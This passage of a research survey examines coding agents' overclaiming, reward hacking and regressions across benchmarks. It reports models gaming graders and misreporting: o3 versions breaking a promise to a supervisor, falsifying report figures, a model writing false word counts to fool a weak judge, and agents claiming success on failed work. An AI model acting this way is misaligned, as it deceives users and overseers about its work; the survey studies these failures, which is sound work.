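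The proposed cause, rewards during training, is even less certain. Smyth and colleagues offer it as a possible explanation and say testing it was beyond the scope of their work. They compared finished models, whose makers trained them in different and largely undisclosed ways. Models may also learn to overstate their work from human writing, before any reinforcement learning, because people often describe their own work as more thorough than it was. To separate these influences, researchers have to change the reward, or what the model believes about it, and see whether the model's reports change.

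### Experiments that change the reward

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives a small example from a model trained to imitate software environments by predicting what a tool would return. Most of the reward came from a model judge. During training, the model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The developers responded by basing part of the reward on automatic checks and having the judge require exact matches where only one output could be right. The model was simulating tools, not reporting on its own work, but the incident shows how a judge that favors confident wording can train a model to produce it.

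In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents that swapped these preferences. This conflict matters because a model told only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

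Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool that would let them finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify figures in a regulatory report. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the model's honesty had come to depend more on what it thought would score well.

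This is the most direct evidence here that reinforcement learning can make honesty depend on the grader, but it comes from one training run of an old model, and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that they could pass by altering the tests. Both became more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences than the original versions, one of them much more so. That comparison measured only neutral choices of coding style, so it isn't direct evidence about honest reporting.

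According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. The training may have helped, but there is no comparable figure for the same models without it.

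OpenAI's later *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that rewards honest reporting separately from the main answer. The model answers the user, then writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep any reward it gained by cheating and earn more by admitting it.

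*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose a genuine attempt at a coding task passes 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. The trick then earns more reward on average for the main answer. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed 50% of the time, but a model that admits the trick can point to exactly what it did. If the grader can confirm an honest admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

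To test this, the researchers deliberately used the same weak judge to reward answers for compliance and confessions for honesty. The tasks required sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The weak judge rated its answers as increasingly accurate, while a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse. Over the same training, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

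The tasks were short writing exercises, not long coding sessions, and OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept. The method did not make the main answer more honest, so a user who read only that answer would still have seen the false word counts. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. Almost all failures to confess came when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. A reward for honest confession would probably not have exposed the cleo regression, since GPT-5.6 believed there was no earlier behaviour to preserve.

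## Third view: test design and missing safeguards explain much of the problem

In the cleo case, GPT-5.6 broke two tests that a real project would probably have kept and rerun. On the third view, much of the recorded breakage arises because benchmarks omit safeguards such as rerunning earlier tests, or because their hidden tests reject work that did what the user asked.

### Tests that demand more than the request

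Hidden tests usually come from one developer's solution, so they can require details that the task doesn't ask for. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes two examples that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had already screened. In one, the agent must make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a helper function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution without a function of that name fails. In the other, the description reports one missing result in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover other problems it doesn't mention.

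OpenAI audited 138 tasks and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. But as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) explains, OpenAI had chosen tasks that models solved inconsistently, so the share across all 500 tasks is probably much lower.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read the description and fail-to-pass tests for every task in the set and judged whether all reasonable correct solutions would pass. For 23% of the tasks, both models thought some correct solutions would fail. On average, 31% of the 30 best submissions to the public leaderboard solved these tasks, compared with 88% for the rest.

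To check the judges' verdicts, the researchers had Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements, then regraded 2,186 patches (submitted code changes) that had failed only fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed. Loosening a fair test also lets incorrect patches pass, so the researchers repeated the procedure on tasks that neither judge had questioned. There, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of regraded patches that were correct but rejected by the original tests.

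These results cast more doubt on silent misses than on regressions, because the judges examined only fail-to-pass tests, which check new behaviour. On the disputed tasks, 90% of failing patches failed only those tests. On tasks that neither judge questioned, 51% did, and the other 49% broke something that had worked.

A mismatched function name is also an unlikely cause of a regression in BOBA-Bench, because the test passed just before the edit, so the functions it calls already had the expected names. The test can still be unfair if it checks a detail that wasn't requested, which an agent might match by chance at one request and change at the next.

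Counting only failed assertions, where a test runs and gets a wrong result, would exclude tests that stop because a function is missing under the expected name. But it would also exclude a real regression in which the agent deleted a function that other programs use. And it would still count failures of a Django test that requires a date-selection widget to return the exact text "0-0-0" for an impossibly large date, although the task asked only that the widget not crash.

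Cuadron and Gupta's grader counts both kinds of failure, but they also looked for unfair tests case by case. The model that classified 795 failures as the tests' fault classified another 743, which had looked suspicious or unclear, as the agent's fault. In the final labels, which no human has checked, regressions still make up 48% of the chains' first failures.

Builders can also try to prevent unfair tests before any agent starts work. *FeatureArc* (2026) includes an interface contract alongside the written requirements, so agents have less need to guess names. For their benchmark, Feng and colleagues had separate authors write the tests and the reference solution from the same specification, so that the tests would not simply copy one solution's details. Human reviewers inspected each task before and after four coding models attempted it.

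Cuadron and Gupta had two models attempt their specifications in advance, and neither model ever solved about 20% of those in the final benchmark. Yet when these specifications appeared in chains, agents passed them only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the others. The unsolved specifications were evidently possible to satisfy, even if some depended on a lucky guess.

*TestJack* (2026) reports incomplete prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, even though those prompts were written from scratch and reviewed.

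Hidden tests can also let wrong work pass. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote extra tests for patches that had passed everything in SWE-bench Verified, and 26.8% of the patches failed them. But extra tests can be unfair. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks in SWE-ABS, a stricter version of the same benchmark, had to be revised or removed because they depended on particular behaviour of the original developers' patch.

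### Checks that benchmarks leave out

Many software teams automatically run their regression suite on every proposed change, a practice called continuous integration, and have a colleague review the change before it enters the shared code. BOBA-Bench leaves out both checks and any memory of earlier requests. It therefore measures how often an unsupervised agent breaks earlier requirements, and far fewer of those failures may reach users in a well-run project.

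Some benchmarks restore part of this support and still record regressions. Feng and colleagues let agents keep the whole conversation, sent them reports of failed requirements, and gave them up to two chances to make repairs at each stage. The reports raised the share of tasks completed from 51.6% to 64.1%. Even so, 11.4% of the requirements that agents had previously met failed a later check.

*LoopsBench* (2026) releases tests as the work proceeds and keeps them in force afterwards, but agents still broke earlier work under all four workflows it compares. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases each round's requirements on the tests that currently fail. Most of the 20 models it evaluates still broke a passing test at some point in more than three-quarters of the tasks.

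None of this shows that continuous integration fails. Chen and colleagues, for example, count every break, even if a later edit repairs it. A team that rejected any change with a failing test would block every regression its suite could detect. But with agents that break things this often, the team would depend heavily on the suite's coverage.

Less informative feedback can also cause regressions. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. But the share of chains with a regression also rose by 3 to 9 points, since an agent that doesn't know what is wrong can break something else while trying to fix it.

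It is less clear how often real projects apply these checks to agents' work. Much of the evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project's shared code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, though someone may have read those changes without leaving a comment. It also cites Alam and colleagues, who list failing tests among the most common reasons agents' fixes remain unmerged, so automatic tests do stop some bad changes.

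It is unclear from their own data how much review helps. Across all projects, agents' pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. But within a single project, and after adjusting for the number of files, a pull request with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. This may be because difficult changes attract more discussion.

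### How often people's changes need fixing

People also break working code, so an agent's regression rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide a partial one. They compared 6,774 agent pull requests merged into popular open-source projects with 5,044 merged pull requests by people. The agent pull requests came from five agents, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, and date from December 2024 to July 2025. The human ones are mostly from the first half of 2025.

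For each pull request, the researchers looked for a bug fix merged within the next 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. Sharing a file does not prove a connection, so two researchers labelled a sample of these pairs, and the team used Claude Opus 4.8 to label the rest. They counted a fix as verified only if it corrected the specific change made in the first pull request. The comparison below covers pull requests from the same period, each with a full 30 days of follow-up.

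| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Within the same projects, agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a verified fix (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute gap is small, about 1.3 percentage points. Counting every later fix to a shared file, instead of only verified ones, would have made both rates about six times as high.

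Verified fixes are an imperfect measure of regressions. A fix may complete a feature that never worked, and the data omit any regression that nobody notices within 30 days. Agents and people may also have worked on different kinds of tasks, and these agents are older than the models in BOBA-Bench. Still, the comparison suggests that in popular projects, with their existing checks, agents' merged changes needed visible repairs somewhat more often than people's.

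Many benchmarks use real developers' changes, but they generally can't supply a human regression rate because their builders keep only histories in which the developers' code passes the tests. For example, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires each developer patch to pass the tests of all earlier changes, except where a later change deliberately redefines the behaviour.

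Suppose developers broke something in 10 of 100 candidate sequences. If a benchmark builder discards those 10, the developers' regression rate in the remaining 90 is zero. BOBA-Bench selects its chains in a similar way. Also, if the developers later broke an old behaviour by accident, its grader drops the test for that behaviour, as if the change were intended.

This selection makes sense for grading agents because it removes tests that even the original project could not satisfy. But it also means we cannot use the developers' perfect record to estimate how often people cause regressions. The developers could also run their tests, and the project history may omit drafts that they corrected before saving. A fair comparison would require programmers to work through the same requests without seeing the hidden tests.

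### Newer models break less

If newer models break far fewer requirements, current figures may soon be out of date. In BOBA-Bench, the regression rate of Anthropic's Opus models nearly halved in four months. The models also became better at reviewing code, although they were very poor at it to begin with. The last column below shows how often each model rejected a wrong implementation and accepted its correct counterpart.

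| Model | Released (2026) | Attempts with a regression | Pairs reviewed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 42.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 28.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 22.9% | 18.8% |

OpenAI's Sol models improved less. GPT-5.6 Sol had a regression in 42.2% of attempts, compared with 37.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Chen and colleagues found a similar trend earlier in 2026, with newer models always scoring higher than older ones from the same provider on a measure of how many tests pass over successive rounds. That measure counts new features as well as preserved ones, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer regressions.

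Preserving old behaviour and repairing failures can also improve separately. Feng and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept more earlier requirements working than V4 Flash, but its repair rate for failed stages was only about half as high. Both models completed 70.5% of the tasks.

Familiarity with the code might explain some of the improvement. Cuadron and Gupta gave models the first 40% of real code changes from the benchmark's projects and asked them to continue. Opus 5.5 reproduced the rest almost word for word in 19.2% of cases, compared with 4.9% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 did not complete more chains in the projects it had memorised, though the margins of error are too wide to rule out an effect.

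The trend suggests that agents will cause fewer regressions on similar tasks, but the number users encounter also depends on how much work they delegate. Opus 5.5 got through 20 requests without a regression in 77.1% of attempts. If its risk per request stayed the same, it would get through 100 requests without one only 27% of the time (0.771^5). Users may also give better models larger tasks and check their work less. The regression rates do not take into account what agents write in their reports, so they do not measure whether agents are more likely to disclose the regressions that remain.

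### Effects on the other two explanations

Unfair tests also weaken some of the evidence about false reports. When a hidden test rejects correct work, an agent that called the work complete was telling the truth. Unfair tests may have caused some of the 300 sampled silent misses, in which 79% of agents claimed success. If they caused 17%, as in the larger set of failures, about 50 of the 300 submissions were correct. This estimate is rough because the two samples come from different set-ups.

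Test design cannot explain the explicit overclaims in OverclaimBench, or the regressions that remain even when agents have earlier messages, failure reports and carefully reviewed tasks. Continuous integration could stop many of these regressions before they reach users, but only where someone has written a test for the old requirement. BOBA-Bench's regression rates therefore apply most directly to people who let an agent make many changes without such tests, and they probably overstate how often regressions would get past a team that has them.

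## How often working behaviour stops working

Benchmarks of repeated editing give very different figures for how much agents break. In one, agents lost 11.4% of requirements. In another, most models caused regressions in more than three-quarters of their tasks. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of requirements and the second is a share of tasks. The benchmarks also tested different models under different rules.

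### Requirements that worked and then failed

The 11.4% comes from FeatureLoop, the October 2026 benchmark by Feng and colleagues. In each of its 61 tasks, an agent develops one feature of an existing project over two to eight stages. The tasks come from 34 projects, which are written in five programming languages and include web services, command-line tools and browser applications. Every stage adds at least one requirement group, meaning a few related behaviours that the grader tests together. For example, one group in the drawing program covers creating a connected shape and attaching its line.

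All 12 models ran in Claude Code. When a requirement failed, a separate model described up to two visible problems in ordinary language, much as a user would, without revealing the hidden tests.

Feng and colleagues calculated retention for requirement groups that had passed at least once and had a test result at a later stage. They counted a group as retained only if it passed all of its later checks, including the final one. Agents retained 569 of these 642 groups and lost 73. The same requirement can appear up to 12 times in these totals, once for each model.

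| Model | Working requirements checked again | Still working | Retention | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 57 | 100.0% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 61 | 98.4% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 56 | 94.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 50 | 46 | 92.0% | 57.4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 51 | 46 | 90.2% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 46 | 86.8% | 60.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 59 | 51 | 86.4% | 65.6% |
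| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 47 | 85.5% | 70.5% |
| Hy4-Preview | 55 | 47 | 85.5% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62 | 52 | 83.9% | 70.5% |
| Hy3 | 33 | 27 | 81.8% | 36.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 46 | 33 | 71.7% | 63.9% |

Models that complete more tasks do not always keep more of their working requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more tasks than Qwen 3.8 Flash (70.5% against 57.4%) but kept a smaller share of its working requirements (85.5% against 92.0%). The counts behind these differences are small, though. GPT-6 Astra kept all 57 of its working requirements, but a model with a 5% chance of losing each one would do the same about one time in twenty, so the result does not show that Astra never breaks anything. Grok 4.6 accounts for 13 of the 73 losses, and without it the overall loss rate is 10.1%.

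The 11.4% figure is based on 642 of a possible 2,508 cases (209 requirement groups for each of 12 models). To be counted, a group had to pass at some point and then have a usable result at a later stage, which excludes everything requested at the final stage. The figure also combines requirements that went through different numbers of later edits, from many for a first-stage requirement in a long task to far fewer for one from the second-to-last stage, so it is not the risk from a single edit.

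A single mistake can also cause several regressions. In one run on NextChat, a chat application, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a failure report, then introduced an error in the second that stopped the program from processing messages. Grok kept adding features through the remaining four stages without fixing the error, and the run scored one out of six. Feng and colleagues counted 15 regressions in that run, out of 104 in the whole experiment.

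### Runs in which anything breaks

SWE-CI, the March 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, counts regressions at the level of whole tasks. In each of its 100 tasks, drawn from 68 Python projects, an agent must develop an older version of a project until it passes a newer version's tests. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart.

Two agents, normally running on the same model, share the work. An "architect" reads the failing tests and the code, then writes a document with up to five requirements. A "programmer" implements them. The grader then runs all the tests, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

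Chen and colleagues measure progress with a quantity they call normalized change. If *s* tests pass at the start, *t* pass in the newer version and *n* pass now, the score is:

- (*n* − *s*) / (*t* − *s*) when *n* is at least *s*
- (*n* − *s*) / *s* when *n* is below *s*

A score of 1 means the agents' code passes as many tests as the newer version, and −1 means they have broken every test that passed at the start. Suppose 100 tests pass at the start and 150 pass in the newer version. An agent that reaches 120 scores 20/50, or 0.4. If its next edit makes 15 more tests pass but breaks five that passed before, the total rises to 130 and the score still rises to 0.6. If the total instead falls to 90, the score is −10/100, or −0.1.

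Normalized change can rise even when working behaviour breaks, so Chen and colleagues also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which the model never breaks a passing test. The rate was below 0.25 for most of the 20 models, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, exceeded 0.5. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is too close to half to show a general trend.

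These figures are probably worse than they would be in practice, because SWE-CI forbids both agents to run any tests and tells the programmer that an external system handles verification. The programmer can read the test files but cannot find out whether an edit has made one fail until the round is over. In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before nearly every submission. SWE-CI therefore partly measures how often models break things when they edit without testing. Its models are also at least several months older than FeatureLoop's.

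Longer runs are also more likely to lose a working requirement, because the risk adds up across requirements as well as requests. If every working requirement has an 11.4% chance of failing later, and the failures are independent, a run with *k* working requirements loses at least one with probability 1 − 0.886^*k*. This is 45% for five requirements and 77% for twelve. Real losses tend to come in clusters, as in the NextChat run, so fewer runs would be affected than the formula predicts. But SWE-CI counts every test over up to 20 rounds, so a regression has many chances to appear in each task.

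FeatureLoop's runs are much shorter. Its 642 cases come from 732 runs, less than one case per run. Since 15 of the 104 recorded regressions happened in a single run, at most 90 runs (12%) had a recorded regression. The true number may be slightly higher because some stages have no usable test result.

Regressions recorded for the same model can vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra had only two recorded regressions in its 61 FeatureLoop runs, whereas Cuadron and Gupta found at least one in 35.1% of its attempts at BOBA-Bench. BOBA-Bench has longer chains, uses fresh conversations and provides no failure reports, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell which of these matters most.

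### Requirements that never worked

On the first try, agents in FeatureLoop met 717 requirements that brought new information, but in 76 of those cases (10.6%) some other requirement was failing. That rate is close to the 11.4% loss rate, but it includes requirements the agent had never met as well as ones it had broken.

Feng and colleagues also reviewed all 263 failed runs and looked for the earliest mistake that explained each failure. That mistake was a regression in only 13 runs (4.9%). Far more often, the agent had implemented the wrong behaviour, left the program unable to build or run, or written code that never reached the user. One agent successfully tested an internal function for merging data, but the live service kept using the old code. The 4.9% probably understates the role of regressions, because the reviewers had a separate category for edits that stop a program from starting,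 and such edits also break everything that worked before.

Early failures have an especially large effect on scores in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026). In this benchmark, agents write a program from scratch and then extend it through three to eight checkpoints, each with a new specification. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. The benchmark has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints, and the agent never sees the tests or its results.

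Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates. For the core rate, a solution must pass only the tests for behaviour stated or shown in the current specification. For the isolated rate, it must pass all tests for the current checkpoint, including those for error handling and less obvious cases. For the strict rate, it must also pass every test from earlier checkpoints.

| Model | Core | Isolated | Strict |
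|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 60.7% | 26.0% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 20.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 20.9% | 8.2% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate of the 15 models. It passed all of the current tests at 55 checkpoints. At 29 of those it also passed all of the older tests, and at the other 26 it failed at least one. Orlanski and colleagues call the older tests "regression" tests, but some of them are tests that the agent never passed. As in BOBA-Bench, one early mistake can make every later checkpoint count as a failure. The gap between the isolated and strict rates therefore measures how much failures on older tests lower the score, but not how many of those failures are regressions.

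Orlanski and colleagues built the benchmark mainly to study how agents' code deteriorates. They measure "structural erosion", roughly the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Erosion rose during 77% of agent runs, compared with 53% of the human projects they examined. But it had almost no relationship with whether the next checkpoint would pass (a correlation of −0.018, where 0 means no relationship). When they asked GPT-5.5 to write cleaner code, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model's strict solve rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Messy code may still slow its maintainers down, but there is little sign here that it explains the failures.

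EvoCode-Bench, by Shen and colleagues, ends an attempt at the first failed round. Its 26 tasks contain 227 rounds, between 5 and 15 per task, and the agent receives the next request only if its program passes every test still in force. All remaining rounds score zero, so a failure carried over from an earlier round can't affect a later one, but the agent also gets no credit for later rounds it might have passed.

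In the longest tasks, a small request can depend on a lot of earlier work. One such task asks for a program that processes data tables. Round 5 replaces the method for computing checksums, short codes that show whether a file has changed. Round 10 renames the field that stores them, and round 12 corrects a default setting. Round 15 changes another set of codes and adds one simple feature, but its tests also cover every requirement from the previous 14 rounds that still applies.

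Shen and colleagues compare two scores for each of 13 models. For the persistent score, the agent builds on its own code throughout, and a round counts as solved if any of four attempts reaches it and passes. For the single-round score, the agent handles each request separately, starting from a correct reference solution to all the earlier ones.

| Model | Single-round score | Persistent score | Gap (points) |
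|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 54.0% | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 44.0% | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.1% | 4.6% | 39.5 |

The gap was about 22 to 40 points for every model except MiMo-V2.5, which did better in the persistent setting. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the accumulated state of the agents' own code. But stopping at the first failure would produce a gap even if building on that code were no harder than building on the reference solution.

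Suppose an agent completes any request 77% of the time, about the same as Opus 4.7, no matter who wrote the existing code. It reaches and passes round *i* with probability 0.77^*i*, which averages about 34% over a nine-round task. Taking the best of four attempts would raise this to about 70% if the attempts failed independently, and would not raise it at all if they always failed together. Opus 4.7 scored 54%, which is within that range. The gap between 77% and 54% therefore doesn't show whether the agent's own earlier work caused considerable damage or none.

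Shen and colleagues also report that, when started from the reference solution, the models could solve 57% of the 21,234 rounds they had failed in persistent runs. However, a trial ends at its first failure, and the data contain only 3,342 first failures, so most of the 21,234 must be rounds that the agents never attempted and that scored zero automatically. In the single-round test, the models could also solve 15% of the failures from round 1, presumably by chance, since round 1 has no earlier work to build on.

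Many of the failures could not be regressions of anything the user had requested, because the agent had not yet completed the first request. Averaged over the 13 models, at least one of four attempts passed round 1, which tests that request, in only 46.7% of tasks.

A language model labelled the failures, and the researchers checked every label they used. Missed requirements made up 87 to 90% of failures, whether the coding model was strong or weak. Regressions made up 2.4% of failures on requests that added something new, 11.2% on those that corrected earlier behaviour, and 6.4% on those that overturned an earlier requirement. In another 14.9% of failures on that last kind of request, the agent wrongly left the old behaviour in place.

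These shares may understate regressions. The label for a missed requirement covers behaviour that is "still required" as well as newly required behaviour. Under the stopping rule, the program must have passed the tests for any older behaviour one round earlier, so some failures with this label may be regressions. Weak models also had fewer opportunities to break anything. Among the strongest models, regressions made up 35% of the failures at round 2, though there were only 17 failures.

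### The same history under different scoring rules

In each of two invented projects, a user makes five requests and the agent never repairs a mistake. In the first project, the second requirement never works, but the other four do and keep working. In the second project, each requirement works when first implemented, but the edit for the fifth breaks the first. Both programs end with four of five requirements working.

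| Scoring rule | Second requirement never works | Fifth edit breaks the first requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Retention (FeatureLoop) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| No regressions (SWE-CI) | yes | no |
| Isolated rate (SlopCodeBench) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Strict rate (SlopCodeBench) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Persistent score, one attempt (EvoCode-Bench) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The agent that missed a requirement scores better under the first two rules, and the agent that broke one scores better under the other three. An agent can thus have perfect retention and a very low strict solve rate, so a low strict rate or persistent score is not by itself evidence that working behaviour has broken.

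Differences in set-up make comparisons even less reliable.

| Benchmark | Starting point | Requests per task | Does the agent learn of failures? | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLoop | Existing project | 2 to 8 | Yes, in ordinary language | Working requirements that later fail |
| SWE-CI | Old version of a project | Up to 20 | Yes, through the next requirements | Tasks with no regression |
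| SlopCodeBench | Empty folder | 3 to 8 | No | Checkpoints that pass every test |
| EvoCode-Bench | New or existing project | 5 to 15 | No, the attempt ends | Rounds reached with every test passing |

GPT-5.5 scored 52.4% on EvoCode-Bench and 14.8% on SlopCodeBench. The gap doesn't measure how much better it preserves earlier work in one setting than in the other, because the benchmarks use different tasks and tests. EvoCode-Bench also takes the best of four attempts, while SlopCodeBench uses one run. Comparing models within one benchmark is safer because they face the same tasks and rules.

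### Rules in conversations and documents

Some lasting requirements exist mainly as text in a specification. The first specification for the code-search tool in SlopCodeBench tells the agent to skip any file that the program can't decode. The second, which adds support for JavaScript and C++, doesn't repeat this rule. The agent starts that checkpoint without its earlier conversation, so its only record of the rule is whatever code it wrote to implement it.

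*When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies what happens when an agent learns a design gradually. According to a summary by Vaughan (2026), *Specification Drift and SLUMP*, the researchers divided the designs in 20 recent machine-learning papers into 371 individually checkable components. The agent received the whole design in a single prompt in one condition and learned it over about 60 coding requests in the other. SLUMP measures the loss of faithfulness to the design when the agent learns it gradually.

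This is closer to how people develop software than a single complete specification is. But as Orlanski and colleagues point out, SLUMP measures only how well the final program follows the design. It therefore cannot distinguish components the agent broke from those it never built.

Receiving requirements gradually isn't always a disadvantage. In FeatureLoop, agents completed 40.3% of tasks when they had all the requirements at the start and 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, even without failure reports. However, the staged agents had a separate turn for each new request and processed about 75% more text on average, so they had more opportunity to get things right. The comparison doesn't show how staging would affect task completion if the amount of work were equal.

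EvoCode-Bench includes a few tasks that put lasting rules in project documents, such as a specification or a file of standing instructions called AGENTS.md. A request may state only that the document has changed, so the agent has to read it, find what is new and keep following the rest. The average persistent score was 50.1% on these tasks, compared with 20.9% on tasks where brief requests followed a detailed first one, and 20.7% on tasks with a detailed specification at every round.

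Shen and colleagues suggest that a permanent document may help because the agent can consult it again. The low scores on tasks with detailed specifications are some evidence against this, since those agents also had precise written requirements and kept the same conversation throughout. But those tasks were longer, averaging almost ten rounds compared with about eight, and the stopping rule penalizes longer tasks.

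More importantly, there are only four document-driven tasks, with 31 rounds in total. Each task makes up a quarter of a model's score, so a single task can move it by 25 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on them and Doubao-2.0 scored zero. With so few tasks, the average may be higher only because these four were easier.

The tests in EvoCode-Bench also run the finished program without inspecting its source code. They can check whether the program follows a document's rule about output or error messages, but not whether the agent obeyed an instruction to leave a certain file unchanged or avoid a programming technique. An agent could obey such an instruction for ten rounds and break it in the eleventh without losing a point.

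## What passing a test suite does and does not show

Benchmarks of repeated editing use tests to check whether a program still meets a requirement, and agents use tests to decide whether they have finished. But a program can pass every test and still behave incorrectly in ways that none of them checks. Researchers studied this problem closely in the 2010s while working on automated program repair, in which a tool tries to fix a bug using little more than the program and its tests.

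### Repair by trial and error

A repair tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. The failing tests represent the behaviour to fix, and the passing tests represent the behaviour to preserve, much like the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench. Many tools use generate and validate, a method that produces many candidate patches, runs the tests on each one, and keeps the ones that pass.

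GenProg, one of the best-known tools of this kind, repairs programs written in C:

1. It runs the tests and finds the parts of the program that run when a test fails, since the bug is probably there.
2. It creates a set of random patches, which delete code in those places or copy in code from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It runs the tests on each patched program and gives higher scores to patches that pass more of them.
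4. It combines and alters the better patches to make new ones, and repeats the process until a patch passes every test or time runs out.

GenProg has no description of what the program is for. It builds repairs only from code already in the program, on the assumption that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got similar logic right in another.

The export tool from the earlier example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose its name check contains a small mistake:

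```python
def write_row(record):
    if len(record["name"]) < 2:
        raise ValueError("missing name")
    return format_row(record)
```

The check should reject only empty names, but it also rejects a customer called "O". The company adds a test for that customer, which fails. Its other tests all use ordinary names. Changing the 2 to a 1 would fix the bug, but so, as far as the tests can show, would deleting the check:

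```python
def write_row(record):
    return format_row(record)
```

GenProg can easily find a patch that passes every test but lets the tool export records with no name. It can find the correct patch only if the right line happens to exist elsewhere in the program.

Program repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every available test. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) defines a plausible patch as correct if it behaves the same way as the fix the developer intended, and as overfitting if it does not. The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it matches its training data closely but does poorly on new data.

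### Patches that deleted the problem

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that the tool had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the 414 patches behind that result, along with patches from two related tools.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
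| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible, and equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only two of the 105 bugs.

Most of the patches didn't produce the right output even on the tests that the tools had used to accept them. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, so a patch could pass while producing the wrong image. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and the evaluation ran it on the patched version. A patch that made PHP crash could crash the script too, and the evaluation sometimes counted the crash as a pass.

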